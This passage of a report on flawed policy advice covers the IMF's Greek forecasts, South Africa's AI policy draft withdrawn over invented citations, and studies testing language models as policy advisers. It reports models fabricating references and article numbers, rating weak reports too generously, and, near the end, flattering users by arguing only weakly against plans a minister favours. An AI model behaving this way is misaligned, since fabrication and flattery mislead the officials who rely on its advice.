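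Blanchard and Leigh found no such error in 1997–2008, when *β* was −0.077, or in a small sample of emerging economies. This fits their explanation that the usual assumption failed because interest rates could not fall and many households and firms could not borrow. When conditions changed, forecasters kept using an assumption that had worked in normal times. Because they applied it to many countries at once, their errors were correlated, as with the pension reforms. Blanchard and Leigh found a similar pattern in forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private firm.

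The OECD disagreed about the cause. Its review of its forecasts, *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (2014), found little evidence that underestimating the effect of budget cuts had contributed much to the errors during the recovery. It attributed them instead to the repeated assumption that the euro crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth had fallen short of forecasts in European countries where governments' borrowing costs were higher than assumed. The OECD also suggested that Blanchard and Leigh's result depended on including Greece.

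The estimate without Germany and Greece answers that last point well, at least for the IMF's forecasts. The OECD may still be right about its own, because by late 2010 it was publishing multipliers closer to 1. The two explanations are also hard to separate. If cuts slow growth, investors may worry more about a government's debts and charge it more to borrow, which slows growth further. Ducoudré's *Revising the multipliers and revising the forecasts* reported that the OECD had accepted that multipliers in the euro area were high when it cut its forecasts for 2012 and 2013.

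Möhlmann and Suyker, writing for CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting institute, repeated the study with figures from October 2015. They found the largest error for 2010–11, when the troika designed the Greek programme. With a *β* of −1.311, it was even larger than in the original study. The error was close to zero for 2013–14 and 2014–15, and not statistically significant for 2011–15 as a whole. Either multipliers had fallen as the crisis eased or forecasters had learned from their mistake.

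These are averages across countries, so they cannot give the multiplier for Greece. They also don't show that Greece should have avoided cuts. Blanchard and Leigh warned against that reading, since the short-term effect on growth is only one consideration when a government has large debts.

### "With high probability"

The IMF had a rule that should have forced it to make a decision about Greece's debt before lending. In 2002, after a series of crises in which it had made very large loans, it decided to exceed its normal lending limits only if a rigorous analysis showed "a high probability" that the borrower's public debt was sustainable. The rule's purposes included protecting the IMF's decisions from political pressure and avoiding the use of public money to repay private lenders when a country's debts were too large. The IMF's board had considered and rejected an exception for cases that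 posed a risk to other countries.

In 2010 staff could not say that Greece passed this test. They were sharply divided. Some thought the debt could not be sustained without restructuring, while others thought it could be, with the right policies and enough money. The official position was that the debt was sustainable, but not with high probability. After interviewing those involved, Schadler doubted that many of the staff held this view. It was a compromise between the two camps, and it gave the board little idea of how far apart they were. It also included no numerical probability, so nobody could later say how wrong it had been.

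The IMF then changed the rule. A few sentences in the staff report on the loan said the high-probability test did not have to apply where a crisis threatened to spread internationally. When the board approved the loan on 9 May 2010, it also approved this exemption for all future cases. Some directors preferred an exception for Greece alone, but the IMF's lawyers told them the board had no power to grant one. They also could not vote on the loan and the rule change separately.

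The directors had received no warning beyond the staff report, although management had been considering ways to change the rule since at least late April, according to Wyplosz and Sgherri. One director told Schadler they had felt "cornered". No director voted against or abstained. Several asked to discuss the subject again soon, but the board did not do so for three years. By then the IMF had also used the exemption for Ireland and Portugal. The board abolished it in January 2016.

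The staff report tested what would happen to the debt if things went worse than planned, but most of the tests were mild. In one, growth was one percentage point lower each year, which would have left output about three points below the forecast by 2012. The real shortfall was more than 11 points. Debt became clearly unsustainable only in a test that combined several problems, where it rose to more than 220% of output by 2020. The main forecast also assumed that Greece would carry out every promised measure, so it described what would happen if the plan succeeded rather than the most likely result.

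### Eighteen months of small revisions

The staff had an excuse for a poor first forecast, since they had only weeks to prepare it. They had much more time for the updates, which Schadler compared:

| Date of forecast | Expected output in 2012 compared with 2009 |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | −5.5% |
| December 2010 | −6.1% |
| July 2011 | −7.5% |
| December 2011 | −12.0% |
| Outcome, in October 2015 figures | −17.8% |

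The outcome is slightly worse than the 17% in the 2013 evaluation because statisticians later revised the data. The longer-term forecast changed even less at first. Staff lowered expected total growth from 2009 to 2020 by only 0.7 percentage points between May 2010 and July 2011, then by more than ten points in December 2011.

Staff told Schadler that a large revision was hard to justify because the bad news arrived gradually, with no clear event to prompt one. They also had a strong reason to avoid one, because a realistic growth forecast would have shown that Greece could not repay its debts on the agreed terms. The lenders would then have had to provide more money or restructure the debt. The IMF also needed its European partners' agreement to change the main assumptions. Wyplosz and Sgherri found strong and growing concern in internal documents from late January 2011. The large revision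 came almost a year later, only after the troika had decided on restructuring.

Schadler recommended that the IMF fully re-examine any exceptionally large loan within six months, without presuming that changes must be small. Wyplosz and Sgherri wanted IMF staff to analyse policy under a range of assumptions and prepare for the worst of them.

In March 2012 Greece finally restructured its debt and cut what it owed private investors by 60%. By then many foreign banks had been repaid or had sold their bonds, often to official institutions, so less of the loss fell on them. Greek banks still held about €40 billion of the bonds, and the restructuring wiped out their capital. Greece then needed an estimated €50 billion to rescue its banks, five times the amount set aside for them in the 2010 programme.

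### The case for the lenders

The IMF was open about the risks. Its staff wrote in May 2010 that the programme was ambitious, that the reforms would be painful and that a modest setback could send the debt out of control. Its growth forecast was also more cautious than the private average that month. The IMF expected output to fall by 4% in 2010 and 2.6% in 2011, compared with private averages of 3.6% and 1.6%.

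That comparison is a fair defence of the individual forecasters, but it does not show that the forecast was reasonable, because private forecasters may have underestimated the multiplier too. Outsiders were more pessimistic about the debt. The IMF's evaluators list more than ten economists and investors who said between April and June 2010 that Greece would have to restructure or default. At least two large banks proposed easier repayment terms to European governments and the IMF, even though banks stood to lose from any restructuring.

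The lenders' best defence is that Greece would have had a deep recession anyway. Nobody else would lend to it, and the government was spending far more than it collected, even before interest. If Greece had defaulted in May 2010 without rescue loans, it would have had to close that gap within months instead of years, and savers would probably have emptied their bank accounts. The €110 billion in loans let it cut more slowly. A fair comparison is therefore with a programme of smaller or slower cuts, paid for by larger loans or by restructuring the debt at the start.

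Euro-area governments refused both. They doubted that their parliaments would approve a rescue that also forgave some of Greece's debt. Restructuring the debt would have damaged Greek banks and might have led investors to abandon Portugal, Ireland or Spain. The euro area had no rescue fund at the time, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed less than two years earlier. The IMF could have refused to take part, but Greece might then have defaulted.

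The fear was reasonable, but the IMF did little to test it. Schadler found no written comparison of the risks of an orderly restructuring with the risks of repaying creditors in full. One internal analysis, from December 2009, assumed that Greece would default on 80% of its foreign debts and creditors would recover none of that money. In May 2010 Lee Buchheit and Mitu Gulati, two specialists in government debt, published a plan for a negotiated restructuring that they thought would take five or six months. In July 2011 IMF staff concluded that the direct effects of a restructuring on other countries could be manageable with proper safeguards. By then the euro area had a rescue fund, so their conclusion does not prove that restructuring would have been safe in May 2010.

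The IMF's evaluators accepted that the loan was necessary and that the policies were broadly right. They also wrote that restructuring the debt at the start "would have been better for Greece", and that the delay had given the euro area time to protect its other members. Greece was following advice from lenders who had to consider other countries' interests as well as Greece's.

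## AI as a policy adviser: South Africa's withdrawn draft and the tests so far

IMF evaluators could trace much of the error in the Greek forecasts to one assumption because they had the staff's internal documents and several years of results. AI advice has no such record yet. The best-known case is a draft South African policy that the government withdrew before adopting it. Most of the other evidence comes from tests in which researchers gave models policy tasks and compared the output with what people had written or decided.

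### How the draft reached the public

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) grew out of work that began in 2024. Officials published a framework that August, received 32 submissions on it and consulted other departments. By February 2026 the draft had passed two official checks, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The government's impact assessment system, which examines a policy's likely costs and benefits, had certified it, and the directors-general, the civil servants who run South Africa's departments, had agreed to it.

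Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March. The department published it on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Officials described their process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based" and listed 67 references at the end of the draft.

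### The invented articles

On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. The next day News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters had looked up the academic articles in the draft's reference list and asked journal editors about some they could not find. At least six of the references were invented.

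News24 printed five of the draft's citations. One was to the "AI Policy Journal", which does not seem to exist. The other four named real journals, but nobody could find the articles in them. For example, the draft cited a 2021 article on AI and social justice in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, whose managing editor confirmed that the journal had never published an article with that title.

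All five invented articles were supposedly about South Africa or Africa. The genuine academic references were mostly general works on machine learning, so the invented ones made the draft look better grounded in local research than it was. Their local focus may result from how language models work. A model generates text that is likely to follow from a request, and it can produce a plausible author, title and journal whether or not the article exists. If there is little real research on a subject, the model has fewer real sources to offer, and many models guess when they lack an answer.

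The department at first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. But Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the document's credibility, as reported in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and a formal notice on 12 June completed it.

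### Why the checks missed them

The draft had passed the impact assessment, the directors-general, the minister's office and Cabinet. Malatsi later said that his office had been "very, very robust" in its comments from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But he told MPs in May that they "did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. He was blunter in September, in a quote used as the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

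Each check had a purpose other than verifying citations. An impact assessment examines a policy's consequences, directors-general look for conflicts with their own departments' work, and Cabinet decides whether it wants the policy. The people doing these checks probably assumed that the drafters had read what they cited. That used to be a fairly safe assumption, because a person normally had to find an article before citing it, so mistakes were more likely to be wrong page numbers than articles that did not exist.

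South Africa's science academy responded that researchers, policymakers and institutions share responsibility for the quality of evidence (ASSAf, 2026). That is reasonable, but sharing it also makes it easy for each to leave the checking to someone else.

Malatsi gave two further reasons: the drafters had not disclosed that they used AI, and the department had no way to detect undisclosed use. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told MPs that officials had since said they used ChatGPT to edit the document.

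One person with a search engine could probably have checked the references in a day. The list included 28 submissions from companies, public bodies and others to the government's own consultation, which left 39 items to look up. Yet the government discovered the fault only after journalists had reported it, according to TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026). The fault was therefore caught because the draft was published, but briefings and internal memos, which carry much of the advice that ministers receive, are never checked in this way.

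A second department, Home Affairs, had the same problem on a larger scale. Bettencourt's *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research* reports that News24 found 102 fake references among the 148 in a white paper on immigration. Cabinet had approved this document too, as the department acknowledged in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*. The department said that the text of the white paper did not cite any of these references, and it withdrew only the list. It also ordered a review of its policy documents since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548*. If the department is right about the text, the list played no part in the argument, and anyone who took it as a sign of careful research was misled.

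### A policy that nobody tried

South Africa's AI policy never took effect, so nobody knows whether its commission or its insurance fund would have worked. The draft cited some invented articles as evidence. The failures in Russia, Mozambique and Greece were different, because governments there carried out the advice and the results affected people. A policy that cites invented articles can still be sensible, and the Greek programme failed even though its sources were real.

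It is also unclear how much of the draft came from AI. "Editing" could mean correcting the grammar or rewriting whole chapters, and the department's investigation was still open in June, when ITWeb reported that two officials were under suspension. Malatsi told MPs that the substance had not been widely contested before News24's report, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. That is weak support for the substance, because the draft had been public for only two weeks. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) later raised many questions about it, including who would pay for the insurance fund and how officials would calculate compensation.

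The clearest harm so far is delay. In May Malatsi appointed a chair and six other experts, all unpaid, to advise on a new draft. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that one of their tasks is to recommend real sources to replace the invented ones. This could mean finding evidence for conclusions that officials had already reached. But the experts can also recommend changing or removing parts of the policy, and they will need to do so if the real research doesn't support those conclusions.

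The department first aimed to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that by late October the Cabinet date was March 2027, with public comment only after that. On 24 November, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that officials had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. Unless the schedule improves, the invented references will have delayed South Africa's AI policy by about a year.

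### Six models and 15 Romanian laws

Judging a model's reasoning about a policy is harder than checking whether its references exist. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested this reasoning with 15 Romanian legislative proposals, each of which has an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They showed six models only the proposed changes to the law and asked them to write, in Romanian, the memorandum that most likely went with them. Each model did this five times for each proposal, for a total of 450 memoranda.

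An AI judge then compared these with the official versions and scored them from 1 to 5:

| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Factual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

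The top three models were nearly tied on overall closeness. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly better at finding the right arguments than at getting the facts right, and its memoranda included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu worry that a busy parliamentary assistant would be less likely to check such details in a memorandum with the right structure and vocabulary. They did not test this on any assistants, but something similar happened in South Africa.

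The models did best on proposals that put European Union directives into Romanian law or changed procedures, which averaged 4.53 for closeness. They did worst, at 3.93, on a proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution. Member states all adopt an EU directive for much the same reasons, which many published documents explain. The reasons for funding one religious institution depend on Romanian politics, and for proposals of this kind the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the real ones.

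Lucau and Voicu concluded that ignorance of local context is a bigger danger than a steady political bias. Their results support the concern about context, although the gap is modest and the study covered only 15 proposals. They did not measure political bias, so they cannot compare the two dangers.

The high scores should be read with some caution. The judge never gave less than 3, and it tended to give higher scores to longer answers, which the top three models wrote. The test also treats the official memorandum as the correct answer, although a memorandum of this kind gives the sponsors' argument for their law. A model that repeated the British government's reasons for its failed probation reform would have scored well on a test like this.

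### The IMF's test of its own reports

IMF economists visit most member countries every year and write a report on each one's economy and policies. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, IMF economists Ganum and Atashbar (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models could review these reports as the IMF's own reviewers do. They used 543 reports from 2016 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

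The models rated each report from 1 to 4 on how well it analysed the links between the financial system and the wider economy, how well it assessed the risks, and whether its policy advice dealt with those risks. For the more recent reports, they also answered 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report identified weaknesses in the country's banks. Economists had answered the same questions.

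Ganum and Atashbar counted a rating of 3 or more as high. For the 2024 reports, the three more advanced models (o1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) matched the economists 71–75% of the time on whether a report's rating should be high, and 76–81% of the time on the yes-or-no questions. The older GPT-4o had matched the economists' ratings only 19–59% of the time, depending on the year. The newer models also had better instructions, with examples of how economists had rated other reports, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the models.

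All the models tended to be generous. For o1 and the 2024 reports, the published rates work out at roughly these numbers for every 100 reports:

| | o1 gave a high rating | o1 gave a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Economists gave a high rating** | 50 | 5 |
| **Economists gave a low rating** | 20 | 25 |

The o1 model agreed with the economists on 75 reports, but rating every report highly would have produced agreement on 55. It passed 20 of the 45 reports that the economists thought weak, so a ministry that used such a model to check its own papers would catch only about half of the weak ones. GPT-4.1 had the most balanced ratings of the models tested. Ganum and Atashbar suggested that the optimism might come from the training data or from the way developers train models to be helpful, but they tested neither explanation.

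The models' self-reported confidence in their answers on the 2024 reports averaged 81–88%, higher than their rate of agreement with the economists on ratings.

The models' optimism about documents does not show that they would make optimistic forecasts. A high rating also does not mean that a report is right. IMF staff discussed the risks of the Greek programme at length in May 2010 and still used a multiplier that was too low. A reviewer who checked only whether their report covered the main risks might well have approved it.

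The IMF study is the only test described here with results for low-income countries, which were the subject of 126 of the reports. Differences of at least half a point between the models' ratings and the economists' were slightly more common for low-income and emerging economies than for rich ones. But the models were judging what IMF economists had written about these countries. They might do much worse at advising an official in one of these countries who had no such report to give the models.

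### Four ways to read 63 documents

Officials often need to understand many documents before they make a decision. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, researchers at Cambridge, compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI.

Five experts read the documents by hand and set the standard for depth. They noticed assumptions and connections that the documents left unstated, while the AI models missed important context. A simple statistical program that finds words that often occur together produced 14 rough topics using very few resources, but no quotations to support them.

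The third method was a custom version of GPT-4 that followed written instructions in a chat window. It attached 713 labels to passages in the documents, each with a quotation that a person could check, and the researchers grouped these labels into 12 themes. Turobov and Coyle thought this method best balanced depth and coverage, although the model sometimes produced spurious output or did not follow its instructions.

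The fourth method was a script that sent each document to a model automatically. Because the model read each document separately, it produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes. The researchers had to decide which themes to merge, which left nine. Different merging rules would have given a different list, so the automated method still depended on human judgement. An official who receives only the nine themes cannot see those choices. The British government's Consult tool also groups text into themes, so its users have reason to ask who set the rules for grouping.

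The comparison did not show which list of themes was correct, and there may be no single correct list. Turobov and Coyle found no technical reason to prefer one method in every case. They recommended that a named official approve the method and that departments keep written instructions for each analysis.

### Choosing policies on homelessness

Unlike these tests, *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between policies. The researchers wrote scenarios about homelessness in South Bend (Indiana, US), Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau, each with several possible policies, and compared the models' choices with those of experts. They also used a computer simulation to explore how recommended policies might affect people.

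They found the results promising, provided that local experts help adapt the models to each place. Unlike the other tests, the simulation estimates what might happen after a government takes the advice. But its results depend on assumptions about how people behave, so it cannot show that fewer people in Johannesburg would really be homeless.

### Would newer models do better?

All these studies used models that are now old. The Cambridge researchers used GPT-4 and a 2024 model that could not take in very long documents, a limit OpenAI had largely removed by the release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The newest model in the IMF study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The Romanian study included small, cheap models that were not the best available even when Lucau and Voicu tested them. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher on all three tasks, and may invent fewer article numbers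 and pass fewer weak reports. The 75% agreement rate and the Romanian scores are therefore not good measures of what AI can do now.

A test of newer models would also need a reliable judge. Lucau and Voicu cite earlier research that found models tend to give their own output higher scores, so a model should not score its own output.

A ministry that asks for advice because it lacks expertise would struggle to spot any remaining mistakes. But a model that makes some mistakes could still be more useful than the help a small ministry has now.

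Some of the older findings do not depend much on which model is used. Someone still has to decide how to merge 57 themes into nine. If nobody has written down why a Romanian party wants to fund a religious institution, the reason will not be in a better model's training data either.

### What happens when a government follows the advice

The tests compared models with the sponsors of a law, IMF economists, expert readers or specialists in homelessness. None measured whether following AI advice improves outcomes in a real country, and no other published study appears to have done so.

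Agreement with experts is a poor measure of a model's accuracy, because the experts may all be wrong. In spring 2010, private forecasters were even more optimistic about Greek growth than the IMF. A model that matched their forecasts would have earned full marks on a test of agreement but been badly wrong about growth.

A government could run a better test on local policy by giving an AI adviser to a random half of its municipalities and comparing how much tax each group collected or how many homeless people it housed over the next few years. It would need to record what officials asked and whether they followed the answers, because a good result might come from officials who ignored bad advice. It would also need to know how many officials in the other half were using chatbots on their own phones.

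National policy is much harder to test. A country has one central bank and one pension system, so there is no comparison group, and the results can take decades. Chile's government was still paying for its switch to private pensions almost thirty years later. GPT-5 came out only 15 months after GPT-4o. A developer will probably replace an AI system many times before anyone knows whether a pension reform it recommended has worked.

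## What the cases have in common and where they differ

This table compares the four older cases with South Africa's withdrawn draft. In its last row, "correction" means the first major change to the advice or the policy.

| | Russia, 1992 | Mozambique's cashews, 1995 | Private pensions, from 1994 | Greece, 2010 | South Africa's AI policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who advised** | Foreign economists, including Sachs, Åslund and Shleifer | World Bank | World Bank, IMF and USAID | IMF, European Commission and European Central Bank | ChatGPT, to an unknown extent |
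| **What the advice assumed** | New owners would demand good laws | Traders would compete, and farmers would trust the change | Governments could afford the switch and regulate the funds | Cuts would lower output by half their size | The cited research on Africa existed |
| **How sure it sounded** | Very sure: Yeltsin promised stability within a year | Very sure: farmers would earn nearly $70 million a year | Very sure, with low forecasts of the cost | Open about risks, but with an optimistic main forecast | As sure as a genuine reference list |
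| **Who dissented** | Murrell, and Merry inside the US embassy | Factory owners and Mozambican officials | The ILO, and later Stiglitz | Some IMF staff and outside economists | No known dissenter before publication |
| **Who bore the cost** | Savers and workers | Factory workers and owners | Taxpayers and some pensioners | Workers and pensioners | The department, through about a year's delay |
| **Time to correction** | 4 years, to a company law | 4 years, to a higher export tax | 14 years in Argentina | 19 months, to a realistic growth forecast | 16 days, to withdrawal |

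### Faults that recur, and the cases that don't fit

All but one of the older plans relied on something the country lacked. Russia had no company law when it gave out shares, most Mozambican villages had at most one trading post, and several governments that set up private pension accounts had weak banks. Greece's tax office had too few staff to catch evaders. South Africa is the exception, because its government never carried out the plan.

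Most of the advice was also more confident than the evidence justified. Greece fits this pattern least well, because IMF staff warned about the risks in writing.

Governments often agreed under financial pressure. Mozambique stood to lose more than $400 million in loans, and Greece had large bond repayments due within weeks. Russia was different because Gaidar and Chubais themselves wanted rapid reform, and the fund meant to defend the rouble never opened. The Russian case shows that a government can be fully committed to an unsound plan.

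Critics usually had little influence. Merry's cable changed nothing, and 30 countries adopted private accounts despite the ILO's objections. Protests by Mozambique's factory owners did help keep part of the export tax, but all the large factories closed anyway.

Advisers rarely suffered consequences for their mistakes. In Greece, though, the lenders had €110 billion at risk, which seems to have made their advice worse by giving them a reason to keep an optimistic forecast. Giving advisers a stake in the result may not help if they can put off admitting a loss.

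Correction took more than a year in every case except South Africa's, where anyone could look up a reference.

### Does advice depend on the adviser's training?

Critics mock the IMF for so often telling governments to cut their deficits. *Reading the Fund* (Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek, 2025), a study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined how much that advice varies and why. It covered 3,115 of the IMF's regular reports on 193 member countries from 1998 to 2023. Three language models classified each report's budget advice as tighten, loosen, neutral or unclear, and the study used the majority classification. When the researchers classified 105 reports themselves, the models' classifications matched theirs 86% of the time.

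The IMF advised tightening over the next year or so in 72% of cases and loosening in 12%. It was more likely to recommend tightening in a boom than in a slump, and this pattern became stronger after the 2008 financial crisis, except in 2010–12, when Greece was cutting its budget.

The researchers then looked at the mission chiefs, the economists who lead the IMF's work on each country. American economists call universities near the coasts, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, "saltwater" schools. Economists there tend to think governments can soften recessions. Economists at "freshwater" schools, such as Chicago and Minnesota, have been more sceptical. The table shows how strongly advice responded to the output gap, the difference between a country's output and the level it can sustain. A higher number means a stronger response. The right-hand column comes from an update by Amgalan, Cohen-Setton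 and Korinek (2026), which covers 5,618 reports going back to 1978.

| Mission chief's graduate school | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Saltwater | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Freshwater | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Other | 3.4 | 7.9 |

Even the 2025 differences are modest in practice. Suppose a country has a 72% chance of being advised to tighten, and its output then falls another three percentage points relative to the sustainable level. By a rough calculation from the 2025 figures, the chance falls to about 65% under a saltwater mission chief, 68% under a freshwater one and 70% under anyone else. Amgalan and colleagues also found in 2025 that freshwater chiefs were more likely to recommend tightening whatever the state of the economy, but that difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between countries.

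In the update, Amgalan and colleagues now find little systematic difference between the two kinds of school, though mission chiefs from both still respond more to the economy than other mission chiefs do. The update added 22 years of reports, used newer models and gave them more of each report, so it is hard to tell which change removed the contrast. The evidence for the contrast was already weak in 2025, because the gap between 10.3 and 7.1 was no larger than the standard error of either figure. The data on mission chiefs also end in 2016. Students choose their universities, so a link with education need not mean that the teaching changed their views.

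*Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) provides better evidence that individual advisers matter. It covers the careers of 835 mission chiefs and 15,790 loan conditions from 1980 to 2016. For each chief, it measures whether their programmes in other countries had more conditions than those countries' circumstances would predict, and uses that to predict the number of conditions in the chief's current programme. A chief whose record was one standard deviation above average set about 6% more conditions, or roughly two extra. Chiefs who had favoured tax increases elsewhere set about 13% more conditions requiring them.

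In Bolivia, for example, a mission chief with a Yale degree negotiated the 1998 loan programme without any conditions that expanded the role of markets. In 1999 a Chicago-trained successor took over and immediately required Bolivia to privatise state companies, including its national smelter. Across the whole sample, however, freshwater graduates set much the same conditions as the average chief, while saltwater graduates set fewer spending limits and required fewer market reforms. Lang and colleagues found no significant effect of chiefs' personal leanings in programmes for close allies of the United States, perhaps because powerful governments pay more attention to those programmes.

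The beliefs of the IMF's leaders also seem to affect how it treats borrowers. Copelovitch and Rickard (2021), in *Partisan technocrats*, found that the IMF required less labour market deregulation when its managing director was left of centre. According to *Playing Favorites* (2014), the IMF treated borrowers better when their policymakers shared its officials' economic beliefs. Such an adviser may agree with a minister only because they learned similar economics.

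### The trouble with studying failures

This report covers these five cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often foreign advice fails, or whether it fails more often than domestic advice. If 100 governments followed confident foreign advice and 90 of them prospered, someone who studied only the other ten would still find confident foreign advice in every case.

Bolivia's stabilisation in 1985 had much in common with Russia's reforms. Jeffrey Sachs advised both governments, and both carried out a confident plan very quickly. *The Inflation Stabilization in Bolivia Revisited* (Morales, 1989) reports that consumer prices had risen 625-fold in 17 months. On 29 August, three weeks after taking office, the government of Víctor Paz Estenssoro issued Decree 21060. It lifted most price controls, froze public-sector pay, opened the country to trade and let the peso fall to its black-market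 value. The price of petrol and other fuels rose from about 3 cents a litre to 28.

*Ending the Hyperinflation, 1985-88* (Morales and Sachs, 1990) records that prices jumped by 36.8% in the first full week and fell by 4.6% in the second. Six earlier attempts in four years had failed. Inflation returned briefly in December after the government created too much money, but ministers saw the mistake at once and had prices under control again by mid-January.

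This success came with hardship for many Bolivians. The government declared a state of siege to break a general strike. Unemployment in the main cities rose from an average of 7% in 1981–85 to 10.2% in 1986 and 11.5% in 1988, and many wage earners became self-employed. The state mining company laid off more than 20,000 miners, according to an encyclopedia article, *1982–1985 Bolivian economic crisis*. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the price of tin, one of Bolivia's main exports, fell by 60% in October 1985. Output, which had been falling for years, fell another 2.9% in 1986, then grew in 1987 and 1988.

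Sachs had advised on the programme, so he and Morales had a reason to present it favourably, but the weekly price figures leave little doubt that it ended the hyperinflation. Their explanation of why it worked is more useful than the success itself. By August 1985 sellers often set prices in dollars and converted them into pesos at the current black-market rate, so when the exchange rate stabilised, peso prices did too. Morales and Sachs warned that this might not work in a country with high inflation where people still signed long contracts in the local currency.

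The decree also required little administration from a state that could barely function. Officials no longer had to enforce price controls or ration foreign currency, so more of them could collect taxes. The decree's plans to break up the large state companies needed more administration, and after a year the government had carried out little of them. Russia's voucher scheme, by contrast, created new work for courts and registrars that hardly existed.

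It is also unclear how much of Bolivia's plan came from abroad. Ballivián (2025) wrote that about 80 Bolivian businesspeople had drafted it by mid-1984 and then checked it with Sachs. Country Studies' *Democracy and economic stabilization* also describes the Bolivian private sector's role as crucial, while the encyclopedia article credits Sachs with the design. If Ballivián is right, Bolivia shows the benefit of having an outsider check a local plan, and is weaker evidence for importing a whole plan.

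Bolivia's own policies had also helped cause the disaster. Foreign lenders stopped lending in 1982, and that October a new government took power with trade union support. It fixed the exchange rate far too high and converted dollar contracts into pesos, which drove savers to send their money abroad. It also agreed to revise wages every six months, or sooner if prices rose by 40%. By 1984 the public deficit was 24% of national output, and the central bank was printing money to cover most of it. Morales attributes none of these decisions to foreign advisers. The ministers knew their country well, but they could not refuse the supporters who had put them in power.

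Comparing Bolivia with Russia shows that a plan can succeed even when it is fast and confident. Bolivia's policies of 1982–85 failed even though the people who made them knew the country. The five failures are still useful where the damage can be traced to a particular mistake, such as underestimating the fiscal multiplier in Greece or overlooking the lack of competing traders in Mozambique. These would have been mistakes even if most imported advice worked well.

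### Where AI advisers resemble the foreign experts

Most governments' AI advisers come from abroad, as IMF missions do. A model may have been trained on more text about Mozambique than a consultant could read in a year, but it cannot visit a village and count the traders.

Fluent writing can mislead readers whether the adviser is a person or an AI model. But a polished memo from a Harvard economist was at least evidence that an educated person had spent time on the problem. A model can produce an equally polished memo in seconds, so the polish is almost no evidence of the work behind it.

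Neither an AI system nor a visiting expert has to live with the results of the advice, but the expert has a reputation at stake. People still argue with Sachs about his advice to Russia more than 30 years later, whereas a developer would have replaced an AI model long before then.

The risk of correlated error is greater with AI. The IMF's 835 mission chiefs had different leanings, and each worked on only a few countries at a time, so a chief who was too keen on privatisation could do only limited damage. If dozens of finance ministries consult the same model, they may all get advice with the same bias in the same year.

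Officials can reduce this risk by asking several models. The three models in the 2026 update all classified the IMF's 2019 budget advice to Ireland as tightening but split two to one over its advice on financial regulation, which Amgalan and colleagues printed as an example. The split was a sign that the report was ambiguous. Agreement is less informative, because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistake.

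### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI system has no loan to withhold, so a minister can ignore its advice. Loans appear to affect the advice as well as the pressure to accept it. Amgalan and colleagues found in 2025 that the IMF's budget advice varied much less with booms and slumps when a country had an IMF programme. That may be because such countries have run out of money and cannot spend their way out of a slump, whatever the IMF would prefer. An AI adviser does not face that constraint, but a lender could use one to draft its loan conditions, and the borrower would then be under the same pressure to accept the advice, including any errors the AI introduced.

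Officials can also test a model before they rely on it, which the Russian government could not do with Sachs. They could ask the cashew question twice, once with ten traders in every village and once with one, and see whether the recommendation changes. Old cases are less useful as tests, because the training data probably include what happened next. A model asked about Greece's 2010 budget may use a high multiplier only because economists have since written so much about the low one.

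A model will argue against its own recommendation if asked. In 2010 nobody at the IMF wrote a comparison of restructuring Greece's debt and repaying creditors in full, and a model could now draft one in minutes. But a model's objections are weaker evidence against a policy than a person's. Merry objected to American policy because nearly six years in Russia had convinced him it was wrong, while a model can make either case on request. Users also complain that AI systems flatter them, so a model might argue only weakly against a plan the minister obviously likes.

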